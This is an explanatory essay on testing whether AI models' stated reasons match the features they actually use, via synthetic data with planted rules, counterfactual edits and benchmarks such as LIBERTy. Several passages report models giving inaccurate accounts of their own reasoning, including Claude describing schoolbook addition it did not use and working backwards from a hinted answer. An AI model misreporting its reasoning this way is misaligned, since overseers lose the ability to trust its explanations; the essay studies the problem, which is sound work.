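# Synthetic Scientific Data with Known Rules as a Test of Whether AI Models State the Reasons They Use

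## What a known rule reveals about a model's reasons

Synthetic scientific data are records that a computer program generates from a formula, an explicit rule or a simulation of a physical process. Whoever writes the program knows which features determine each case's label, but this is seldom known for records from hospitals, laboratories or the web. AI researchers therefore use synthetic data to test models' explanations. They give a model these cases, change one feature while holding the others fixed, and compare the reasons the model states with the features that affect its answers.

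Most of the models in this research are language models, programs that write text one word or word fragment at a time. Their developers do not program how they solve problems. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025), which describes research on the company's Claude models, reports that a model learns its own strategies while training on large amounts of data, and that these strategies are encoded in billions of computations that developers cannot read directly. A language model can, however, write about its own work. Many models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and practically any model will explain an answer afterwards if asked.

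These explanations usually read well, but they may not be true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), distinguished faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind an answer, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Training a text generator on human-written explanations can make its output convincing, but doesn't guarantee that the output describes how the model decided. Faithfulness also differs from correctness, because a model that answers for a bad reason and reports that reason has given a faithful explanation. Since nobody can observe the reasoning directly, researchers use indirect tests. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

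### Why a good score leaves the question open

A high score on the usual test does not show that a model is using the right features. In that test, researchers split a dataset at random, train the model on one part and score it on the other. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small neural network, much simpler than those used as language models, that was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same sort but did no better than random guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned to use position. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on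 pictures from the same source could have shown which rule the network used.

Position in this example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data without being part of the rule that generates it. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a paper on detecting fake news and sarcasm, makes the same point about the common 80/20 split, where a shortcut such as text length is equally present in the training and test data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical example, a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

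Even good data may not determine how a model reaches its answers. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained models by identical procedures, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that starts off a program's random draws. The models scored about equally on held-out data but behaved differently on tests that probed particular features. A model can reach a high score in many ways, and which one it learns is more or less an accident of training.

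A further problem with natural data is that nobody knows the rule behind the labels. D'Amour and colleagues describe a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink could be a shortcut, but the surgeons may have known things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show, which would make the ink fairly good evidence. Without knowing what determined the labels, one can't clearly say which it is.

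It can also be hard to alter a natural record one feature at a time. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier method of doing so produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast-cancer records. This could happen, for example, if a patient's age were changed from 50 to 80 in a record that also contains the word "premenopausal". A model's response to an impossible patient is hard to interpret. A simulator can produce any combination of features that its equations allow, together with the correct label.

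### The slow pendulum

Suppose a program simulates pendulums and labels each one slow if a full swing, there and back, takes more than 2 seconds, and fast otherwise. For small swings the period is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g is the acceleration due to gravity, so a pendulum is slow exactly when L exceeds g/π², or about 0.994 m. The formula does not include mass, but the programmer makes mass a predictor of the label by giving 90% of the slow pendulums a heavy weight and 90% of the fast ones a light weight.

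Suppose there are 1,000 pendulums, half of them long. Most of the long ones are heavy and most of the short ones are light, so a model that calls every heavy pendulum slow and every light one fast is right about 900 of them. When asked for its reason, the model writes that the period depends on the length. That is correct physics, so a grader who checks the explanation against the formula will pass it, even though the model based its answers on weight.

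Changing mass and length separately shows which one the model uses. The first test gives each heavy pendulum a light weight and each light one a heavy weight, without changing the lengths. No label changes, because the periods stay the same, but all 1,000 of the model's answers change. The second test restores the original masses and moves each length to the other side of 0.994 m. This changes every label but none of the model's answers.

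The example contains three things that are easy to confuse. The generating rule is the formula that produces the labels, and length is its label-determining feature. The used features are the inputs that change the model's answer when they are changed and everything else is held fixed. The stated features are the ones the model gives as its reasons. Any two of these can agree while the third differs.

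| The model answers by | The model states | Score on the original data | Score with masses assigned at random | What agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| length | length | 100% | 100% | rule, use and statement |
| mass | length | 90% | 50% | rule and statement |
| length | mass | 100% | 100% | rule and use |
| mass | mass | 90% | 50% | use and statement |

A grader who compares statements with the formula passes both models that state length and fails both that state mass. Of the two models that answer by mass, the grader therefore passes the one whose explanation is unfaithful and fails the one whose explanation is faithful. The generating rule describes the data, and it becomes evidence about the model only when someone uses it to construct altered inputs and checks whether the model's answers change.

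Anthropic reports a similar real case. Its researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but develop their own methods for doing it. This case differs from the pendulum example because both methods of adding depend on the same digits. Changing the inputs shows which features a model uses but not how it combines them, so swapping digits would not have exposed the difference, and the researchers had to look at the model's internal computations.

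### Interventions and counterfactuals

The vocabulary for such changes comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In his framework, a set of equations, one for each variable, describes how a system produces its data. An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a constant and keeps the rest, as *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains. For example, do(mass = heavy) means forcing the weight to be heavy, whatever the program would otherwise have drawn.

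A counterfactual concerns one particular case, such as what this pendulum would have done if its mass had been different. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) gives Pearl's three-step procedure for working this out. Abduction infers the background conditions of the case from what happened, action sets the variable to its new value, and prediction works out the result under the original background conditions. With real data, abduction gives an estimate at best. The owner of a simulator can skip that step because they have kept the random numbers used to generate the case.

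Changing a pendulum's length inside the program that generates the data can make a model appear to use length when it uses mass. Suppose the program draws a length first and then draws a mass that matches it nine times in ten. If a researcher changes the length and lets the program run on, the program draws a new mass based on the new length. When the length crosses the threshold, a model that answers by mass will then change its answer in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or in every case if the program reuses its old random numbers. To learn what the model uses, the researcher has to hold the mass fixed and change only the length that the model receives.

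Language models add randomness of their own because they draw their words partly by chance. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) points out that intervening on a model therefore does not by itself determine what a given piece of text would have been under the intervention. The randomness also affects simple comparisons of answers, since the same input can produce different answers on different runs. The accompanying explanation can vary too, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) stresses in arguing against faithfulness tests that rely on single runs.

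### Measuring use and measuring the gap

To measure how much a model uses feature j, a researcher can run it many times on each case and record p, the share of runs in which it answers "slow". The researcher then changes only feature j and records the new share, p′. The use of feature j is the average of |p′ − p| over all the cases. For the model that answers by mass, the use of mass is 1 and the use of length is 0. Causal concept effects are a related but more formal measure. With few runs, chance alone will push the average above zero, so a careful researcher also repeats the unchanged input to see how much p varies.

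The verbalization gap is the mismatch between the features a model uses and the features it states. A feature may be used but unstated, like mass in the running example, or stated but unused, like length. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, combine both kinds of mismatch into one number. They insert a word or phrase into a question and record whether the answer changes (influence) and whether the explanation cites the insertion (mention). In their illustration, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model attributes this to helpfulness. If "secretly" is inserted, the model might decide that Jordan wanted the credit. If its explanation still talks about generosity, the insertion has influenced the answer without being mentioned.

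Cheah and colleagues measure the correlation, across a whole dataset, between whether an insertion influences a model's answer and whether the model mentions it. Many earlier tests looked only at influential insertions, so a model could pass them by mentioning everything. A model that does this scores zero on the correlation. The pendulum model, tested with as many length changes as mass changes, scores −1, the worst possible value, because it mentions exactly the changes that have no influence. The two models tested in the paper, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, scored near zero before special training. Cheah and colleagues also stress that faithfulness is not a property of a dataset, because a phrase that influences one model may have no effect on another. Researchers therefore have to repeat the interventions for each model, however well they know the rule behind the data.

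Deciding what counts as a mention can be difficult. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the language model that judged whether reasoning texts mentioned a hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so most of the mentions it reported were not there and it missed most of the real ones. Synthetic data make this somewhat easier because the list of possible features is short and known in advance, and a researcher can ask for the rule in a fixed form that a program then checks.

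Mayne and colleagues object to such measures because changing one feature at a time misses interactions between features. This is a reasonable objection. If a model answered "slow" only for pendulums that are both long and heavy, changing the mass of a short pendulum would not change the answer, and someone who tested only short ones would conclude that the model ignores mass. Mayne and colleagues hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. If a model's verdict on heart disease changes between two patients who differ only in age, its explanation should have led the observer to expect that. In a post about the same work, they give the example of a hiring model whose stated reasons exclude gender and race. An observer would expect its decision to stay the same when either is swapped. Likewise, an observer who believed the pendulum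 model's explanation would expect a change of mass to make no difference, and would be wrong 1,000 times out of 1,000. The two approaches seem to me less opposed than the objection suggests, because a simulator can vary several features together as easily as one.

### When the stated rule is wrong

Suppose a model has seen some labelled pendulums and states that heavy ones are slow. This is false, but the model has not necessarily failed, because the examples may have been ambiguous.

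A set of examples identifies a rule if that rule is the only allowed one that fits them all. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) require this in their experiments on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They use enumeration and theoretical analysis to verify that the examples rule out every allowed rule that behaves differently from the true one. They argue that earlier studies of rule recovery did not explicitly control for this, and so could not separate a model's limitations from ambiguity in the examples.

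If every long pendulum in the data were heavy and every short one light, the rules "long" and "heavy" would fit equally well, and a model that chose "heavy" would have made no error of inference. When length and mass match in only 90% of cases, the hundred exceptions exclude the mass rule, but they may not determine the exact length threshold. If the nearest examples on either side are 0.95 m and 1.05 m long, any cut-off between those lengths fits. If rules like "go by mass, except for the following hundred pendulums" are also allowed, the examples can't single out any rule. Whether the data identify a rule therefore always depends on which rules are allowed.

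If the examples do exclude the stated rule, the error is the model's, and the swap test shows which kind it is. Answers that follow mass suggest that the model failed to learn the rule, in which case its statement is false but faithful to the reason it used. If the answers follow length, the model has learned the right feature but failed to state it. A correct statement warrants the same suspicion, because a language model trained on physics textbooks can produce the word "length" without having learned anything from the examples.

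### Reasons before and after the answer

A chain of thought can help produce the answer because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, whereas an explanation written after the answer cannot. Cheah and colleagues therefore distinguish causal faithfulness, whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, whether the text describes what produced the answer. Mayne and colleagues apply explanatory faithfulness to both chains of thought and later explanations. To test causal faithfulness in the pendulum case, one would change "this one is heavy" to "this one is light" in the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes to match. To test explanatory faithfulness, one would change the mass in the input and check whether the text acknowledges any effect on the answer.

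A model's stated reasons can be false even when it writes them before its answer. Anthropic found that when Claude was given a hard calculation and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number. When Claude did an easier task, taking the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step it stated among its internal computations.

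There is some dispute over whether a chain of thought that omits a hint is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that it may only be incomplete, citing evidence that chains of thought which never mention the hint still carry part of its influence to the answer. This seems a fair objection to treating every omission as a false account. The paper also acknowledges that its measure cannot distinguish compressing a line of reasoning from omitting a separate one, and that doing so would require controlled settings in which the active pathways are known.

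### Another use of "verbalization gap"

Some researchers use "verbalization gap" differently, for information that they can decode from a model's internal states (the numbers it computes between input and output) but that the model does not report. *RELISH* (2026) uses it for quantities that a model encodes accurately but gets wrong when writing out the digits. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a similar pattern, without using the phrase, in which the direction of cause and effect can be decoded from a model's internal states but the model's yes-or-no answers fail to express it.

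Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) measured such a gap in *Structured but Silent*. They took requests that a user might make of an AI assistant and labelled each on whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing beyond a simple look-up, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a label off the model's internal state just before it begins to write, on 1,600 labelled requests. On 920 test requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three labels right 94.0% of the time. The model itself got all three right 68.0% of the time, with the definitions and four worked examples in its prompt. The probes alone were right in 29.6% of cases, and the model alone in 3.6%. Across four models, the gap ranged from 25 to 38 percentage points.

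Part of this gap probably comes from the wording of the requests rather than from anything the models left unstated. A classifier that saw only the words of the requests reached 83.3% after training on the same 1,600 examples, which covers more than half of the distance between 68% and 94%. The probes did better than the best text-only classifier on requests with deliberately misleading wording, at 60.5% against 38.6%, so the internal states do seem to contain something beyond vocabulary. But Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use the decoded information when they choose a tool, so the result is not evidence about which features the models use. For example, a probe could very likely recover the length of each pendulum from the internal states of the model that answers by mass, because the length is in its input, even though changing the length would not change any of its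 answers.

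## Explanation methods tested against planted rules

Researchers were checking explanations against known rules before language models could write explanations. Separate programs, known as feature attribution methods or explainable AI, produced these earlier explanations. They take a trained model and one of its inputs, and score how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. Grading these scores, like grading a model's stated reasons, requires deciding what a correct explanation would be. The obvious candidate is the rule that generated the labels, which is a good standard for some purposes but misleading for others.

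### Invented binding rules for real molecules

Chemists want to know which fragments of a drug molecule make it bind to a protein. Neural networks predict binding well, but a correct prediction doesn't identify the fragments responsible. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, tested whether an attribution method could identify them. They wrote 16 rules for binding to imaginary proteins. Each rule combined up to four of ten common chemical groups with "and", "or" and "not". They then took real molecules from a public database and labelled a molecule as binding if it satisfied the rule, so the labels had no experimental error.

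McCloskey and colleagues also tried to remove shortcuts in advance. For a rule about groups A and B, they collected 1,200 molecules with both groups, 1,200 with only A, 1,200 with only B and 1,200 with neither, so that a model could not use one group as a proxy for the other. They trained two kinds of network that read molecules as graphs of atoms and bonds, and held back about a tenth of the molecules for testing.

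Their attribution method, integrated gradients, starts from a blank molecule x′ whose features are all zero and moves in small steps to the real molecule x. At each step it measures how strongly the predicted binding probability F responds to each feature, and it adds up the responses:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

This gives every atom a score. McCloskey and colleagues graded these scores with an "attribution AUC", the chance that an atom in the rule's fragments scores higher than an atom outside them. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one about 0.5. The ordinary model AUC is the same measure for whole molecules, the chance that a binding molecule gets a higher prediction than a non-binding one.

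| Binding rule | Model AUC, graph convolution network | Model AUC, message-passing network | Attribution AUC, graph convolution network | Attribution AUC, message-passing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no primary amine | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

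The networks classified new molecules almost perfectly under nearly every rule, but the attributions matched the rule well only when the rule was simple. Either the attribution method failed to describe the networks, or the networks had not learned the rules. McCloskey and colleagues tested which was true by editing molecules. In one molecule that satisfied the amine, ether and phenyl rule, the attributions highlighted several ring atoms irrelevant to the rule. When they inserted a carbon between the amine and those atoms, the molecule still satisfied the rule, but the predicted probability of binding dropped from 0.97 to 0.20. They found at least one such edit for every rule without a high attribution AUC.

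These edits are the strongest evidence in the paper because they test the network directly. One successful edit per rule is enough to show that the network departs from the rule, but it is weaker evidence that the attributions would locate the departure in a typical molecule. McCloskey and colleagues acknowledge that they assume integrated gradients are faithful, and they warn that an edit that produces a chemically impossible molecule may change the prediction only because the molecule is strange.

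They then applied the idea to a real receptor, ADRB2. One hypothesis is that molecules bind to it if they have a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a charged amine. They relabelled a public set of molecules by this hypothesis, which gave 934 binders and 14,290 non-binders, and trained a network on the new labels. The network's model AUC was 1.0, but its attribution AUC was 0.11. The attribution scores consistently highlighted only the charged nitrogen group. The hypothesized pattern has nine non-hydrogen atoms, so a ranking with the nitrogen at the top and the other eight at the bottom would score 1/9, or 0.11. After a small edit that broke the rule, the network still gave the molecule a 0.995 probability of binding, which confirmed the problem. A chemist can run this test before trusting attributions on real labels. If a network cannot learn the hypothesized rule from data built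 to follow it, its attributions can hardly confirm the hypothesis elsewhere. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), a later benchmark that uses real molecules and known reasons for the labels, also found limitations in existing explanation methods for graph networks.

### When the trained model does not use the planted rule

McCloskey and colleagues trusted the attribution method and blamed the networks for the mismatch. A benchmark that ranks explanation methods by their agreement with a planted rule must assume the opposite, that the network has learned the rule and any mismatch is the method's fault. Faber and colleagues (2021) objected to this assumption in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. They examined benchmarks for graph neural networks, which classify structures made of nodes and links. In these benchmarks, the label depends on a small planted pattern called a motif.

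*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a simple case in which a network solves the task without using the full planted rule. Suppose graphs in class 0 contain motif A and graphs in class 1 contain motif B. A network can classify them by looking only for B and answering 0 whenever it is missing. On class 0 graphs, a benchmark that checks explanations against the planted motifs will then give full marks to a method that highlights A, even though the network ignores A, and will fail a method that correctly highlights nothing. A good explanation method will also disagree with the planted answer if the network is poorly trained or its architecture forces it to process parts of the graph outside the motif.

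Testing without a planted rule, by deleting parts of the graph to see what matters, can also mislead. If either A or B is sufficient for a class and a graph contains both, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who deletes one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Faber and colleagues therefore kept synthetic data and built three new datasets meant to avoid these pitfalls. The datasets make a trained network more likely to use the planted rule, but they can't guarantee that a particular network does.

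Even a highly accurate model may not use the planted rule. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes a network with an accuracy of 0.9964 on a benchmark where one class is defined by four nodes that are all linked to one another. The paper's explanation method generates graphs that the network assigns to a class, and these graphs suggested that the network was using a looser criterion, which seven other small patterns also met. Graphs containing those patterns belonged in a different class, but the network was highly likely to misclassify them. A benchmark that took the four linked nodes as the correct explanation would have marked this finding as an error. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph networks, acknowledges that it is not always clear whether a model used the supposed ground truth.

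The same uncertainty affects numerical data. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 credit scores from this formula:

Score = 850 + 2.5 × History − 15 × Inquiries − 4 × Delinquencies − 100 × Utilization

Li trained five kinds of model, all with low error, and applied SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the features. For a formula like this one, with independent features, a feature's share in a given case is its weight times its distance from the average. Inquiries are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so their mean distance from the average is 2.5, and their true importance is 15 × 2.5 = 37.5. SHAP gave values between 35.6 and 41.8 for the five models. For two of them, it also reversed the order of delinquencies and utilization, whose true values are close, at 24 and 25.

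Li defines faithfulness as closeness to the relationships in the data, and so presents these differences as a failure of explanations to agree on the truth. That conclusion doesn't follow if faithfulness means accuracy about the model, because the model with the value of 41.8 may respond more strongly to inquiries than the formula does. One could test this by adding one inquiry to each case, keeping the other three features fixed, and checking whether the predicted score falls by 15 points or by a larger amount.

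### A perfect model that uses an uninformative feature

So far the trouble has come from models that learned something other than the planted rule. But a model that never makes an error can also use a feature that carries no information about the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example with two inputs. A signal z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is its sign. A disturbance d is independent of z. The first input mixes the two and the second records only the disturbance:

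x₁ = z + d, x₂ = d

A model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly. It needs x₂, even though x₂ is statistically independent of the label. Such a variable is called a suppressor because it removes irrelevant variation from another input. If d is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, a model given only x₂ is right half the time, the best model given only x₁ is right about 63% of the time, and the best model given both is always right.

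When z = 1 and d = 3, the inputs are x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, and the model computes 1 and answers "positive". If a researcher raises x₂ from 3 to 5 and leaves x₁ alone, the model computes −1 and the answer flips, so x₂ is a used feature by this report's definition. If the researcher instead raises d from 3 to 5 inside the generator, the inputs rise to 6 and 5, the model computes 1 again, and the answer stays the same. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Explainable AI needs formalization* with a variant in which x₂ is a cause of x₁. They conclude that such cases call into question what it means for a model to use a feature.

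Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They worked out by algebra what common explanation methods do with a more general version of the example, in which the noise in the two inputs has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The best linear model then has weights in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

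so with c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5 the uninformative feature gets about the same weight as the informative one. For other values it can get more than twice as much. Most methods credit the suppressor, including integrated gradients, the usual forms of SHAP, and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. A few give it exactly zero. One of these, called Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the simple example above, x₁ gets the variance of z, which is 1, and x₂ gets 0 because d and z are independent. The methods that give zero all take account of how the features vary together in the data, whereas most of the others look at the model alone.

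Tests that remove or scramble a feature also give the suppressor importance. In the simple example, shuffling x₂ among the cases lowers accuracy from 100% to about 59%, below what a model without x₂ would reach. Haufe and colleagues regard this as a flaw in such tests, which many researchers use as a standard of faithfulness.

Giving importance to x₂ is a flaw only if the question is which inputs carry information about the label. If the question is which inputs change the model's answer, x₂ is correct, and a method that gives it zero leaves out half of what the model computes. Haufe and colleagues grant that most attribution methods address the second question, but argue that its answer isn't enough for the purposes people have in mind. Their example is a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The weight could mean that the model uses the attribute to predict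 performance, or that it subtracts the attribute's influence from some other measurement. A single importance score cannot distinguish these, but an explanation in words could in principle, for instance by stating that the model subtracts x₂ to cancel a disturbance.

It is uncertain how often this matters in practice. The algebra covers a linear problem with two features, and real suppressors are seldom perfectly independent of the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same behaviour in many methods on larger synthetic data, but describes the effect on real applications as hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields.

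### LIBERTy and its counterfactual texts

The planted rules above concern atoms, links and numbers. For a model that reads ordinary prose, the relevant features are concepts such as a person's age or profession, and changing one may require rewriting the whole text. An earlier benchmark, CEBaB, used restaurant reviews rewritten by paid human editors. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human editors with an explicit generator.

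The generator is a structural causal model. It has one equation for each concept, which computes the concept's value from its direct causes and a random noise term. In symbols, Vᵢ = gᵢ(causes of Vᵢ, εᵢ). One of the three datasets consists of interviews between nurses and a personnel officer, and the task is to predict whether the nurse experiences no violence at work (0), verbal violence (1) or physical violence (2). Two of its equations, with each result rounded to an allowed value, are:

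Department = 0.5 × Gender + 0.4 × Race + 0.4 + ε_D

Violence = 0.5 × (Gender + Department) − 0.2 × (Age + Race + License + Tenure + Seniority) + 0.8 + ε_V

Each concept has a numerical code, such as 1 for male and 0 for female. Toker and colleagues stress that the equations need not be true of the world, because their purpose is to provide effects of known size.

The program first draws the concept values. It then picks a template, which sets the order of the questions, and a persona, which supplies a few facts about the nurse's life. GPT-4o uses all of this to write the interview. It runs at temperature zero, which removes the random choice of words, so the same instructions should always yield the same text.

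To make a counterfactual, the program changes one concept, keeps all the noise terms, recomputes everything that depends on the changed concept, and has GPT-4o write a new interview from the same template and persona. Toker and colleagues print the case of James, a 43-year-old African American man who works in psychiatry. His race is coded 0, and his age, tenure and seniority are each coded 1. Suppose the noise terms are 0.7 for department and 0.3 for violence. His department value is then 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.6, which rounds to 2, psychiatry. His violence value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2, physical violence. Changing his gender to female lowers the department value to 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, which rounds to 1, intensive care. The violence value falls to 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.1 = 1, verbal violence. In the printed counterfactual, the nurse also works in intensive care.

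The reference for judging explanations is how much the explained model's prediction changes between the two texts. Toker and colleagues call this the individual causal concept effect:

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), ε] − f(x)

Here x is the original text, c → c′ is the change in the concept, ε is the stored noise, and f gives the model's probability for each class. With the noise fixed and no randomness in the writing, only one counterfactual text x̃ is possible, so the effect is f(x̃) − f(x). If a model gives James probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the three classes and gives the counterfactual nurse 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the effect of gender is (+0.1, +0.4, −0.5). The causal concept effect is the average of these individual effects over the population. Researchers have also estimated concept effects on ordinary questions, where no generator exists.

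This effect includes everything that follows from the change, as with the pendulum whose length changes inside the generator. A model that used only the department would therefore show an effect of gender in James's case. An explanation that gave gender no role would be correct for such a model but would still score poorly.

### How the explanation methods scored

Toker and colleagues scored explanations in two ways. The error distance compares the effect that a method estimates with the reference effect, and 0 is perfect. Many methods, however, give importance scores on a scale of their own, and for them only the order can be checked. Order-faithfulness takes two changes, c₁ and c₂, to the same text and asks whether the method M ranks them as the model's behaviour does:

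OF = the share of classes for which ICaCE(x, c₁) − ICaCE(x, c₂) and M(x, c₁) − M(x, c₂) have the same sign

Suppose making James older has the effect (+0.2, +0.1, −0.3). Subtracting this from the effect of gender gives (−0.1, +0.3, −0.2). If a method scores gender as (2, 5, −7) and age as (1, 1, −2), the difference is (+1, +4, −5). The signs agree for two of the three classes, so the order-faithfulness is 2/3. The final figure is an average over texts and pairs of changes. Signs chosen at random would agree about half the time. The measure needs only a ranking, so one could apply it to the reasons a model gives in words, if the model ranked them.

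The other two datasets contain posts from a medical forum, labelled as migraine, sinusitis or influenza, and personal statements from job applicants, labelled by the applicant's quality. Of the five models explained, Toker and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on the generated texts, and gave Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o only instructions. The table gives averages over the datasets and models.

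| Method | How it estimates the effect of a change | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned | finds similar texts with the new value, using an encoder trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | finds texts whose other concepts look alike | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general encoder | finds texts with similar wording and meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
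| Generated counterfactuals | has a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (disease data only) | removes the concept from the model's internal states | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method did much better on some models than on others, with an order-faithfulness of 0.88 for DeBERTa and 0.70 for GPT-4o. It finds similar texts using a DeBERTa encoder trained to predict the same labels, so some of the method's advantage may come from the encoder's resemblance to one of the models being explained.

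Rewriting by a language model had been the best approach on CEBaB, but on LIBERTy it did no better than chance at ordering effects. Toker and colleagues suggest that CEBaB favors methods that edit as people do. That seems right, but LIBERTy has its own bias, toward matching methods. The prompt for the rewriting model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, specified which concepts depend on the changed one but not how they would change in this invented world. The matching methods draw their examples from the generator's texts, which already reflect the planted equations, so the comparison partly tests access to the generator's data. The choice of prompt made a smaller difference. Toker and colleagues describe the prompt that let dependent concepts vary as the best of four, but by their own averages a prompt named "Fix All" had a slightly higher order-faithfulness (0.58 against 0.54).

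### Which models follow the planted effects

The same pairs of texts show how strongly each model responds to each concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities and average them over the texts. They then compare the result with the effect that the equations have on the true label. These are the figures for several concepts in the nurse interviews:

| Concept | Planted effect | Qwen (fine-tuned) | DeBERTa (fine-tuned) | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o |
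|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.27 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Age | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Race | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Department | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 1.20 |
| Seniority | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models can track the planted effects, and that Qwen does so best. That is a fair conclusion for these interviews, but on the job applications DeBERTa's responses were closer to the planted ones overall. Accuracy was also a poor guide to how strongly the models responded to a planted effect. Qwen and DeBERTa classified the interviews about equally well (73.4% and 73.8%), yet DeBERTa responded less than half as strongly to the department as Qwen did.

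Toker and colleagues also report that proprietary language models respond much less to demographic concepts, and attribute this to companies' training to reduce bias. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-4o is the only proprietary model in the study. In the nurse interviews, its responses to gender and age were well below the planted effects, but its response to race was above. That may be partly because race influences the department in this generator, and GPT-4o responds strongly to the department. On the job applications, its responses to all three demographic concepts were below the planted effects, but so were its responses to certificates and volunteering. Llama barely responded to any of the seven concepts in the interviews, with values between 0.21 and 0.23. Training against demographic bias would not explain this. Neither model had seen the invented equations, so there was no particular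 reason for their responses to match them.

### Counterfactuals of "silver" quality

Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver" because the generator and its texts are synthetic. If GPT-4o, which wrote the texts, is counted as part of the generator, the counterfactuals are exact and would deserve to be called "gold". They argue that using synthetic data doesn't undermine the benchmark, since a faithful explanation has to be true of the model, even if it isn't true of real nurses. This is correct for any two given texts, because the difference between a model's predictions on them is a fact about the model, whoever wrote them.

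That difference is the effect of gender only if the new text expresses the new value and otherwise changes only in what follows from that value. Toker and colleagues had 13 people check a sample of the texts. On average, they could find or infer 94.2% of the concept values, but only 84.7% in the job applications, probably because GPT-4o filters socially sensitive details more heavily there. A model cannot respond to a change that is missing from the text, so the missing values could lower every model's apparent sensitivity on that dataset. They alone would not explain why GPT-4o responded less to race than DeBERTa did (0.42 against 0.72), since both models received the same texts.

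Rewriting also changes details that are not in the equations. When asked how he is coping, James says it has been a busy time, while the counterfactual nurse says intensive care is intense but rewarding. If a model reacts to the mood of that reply, the benchmark counts the reaction as an effect of gender. Running GPT-4o without randomness makes such differences repeatable but doesn't keep them small. The readers rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility as the same person in a parallel world, but this is better evidence about the story as a whole than about individual phrases.

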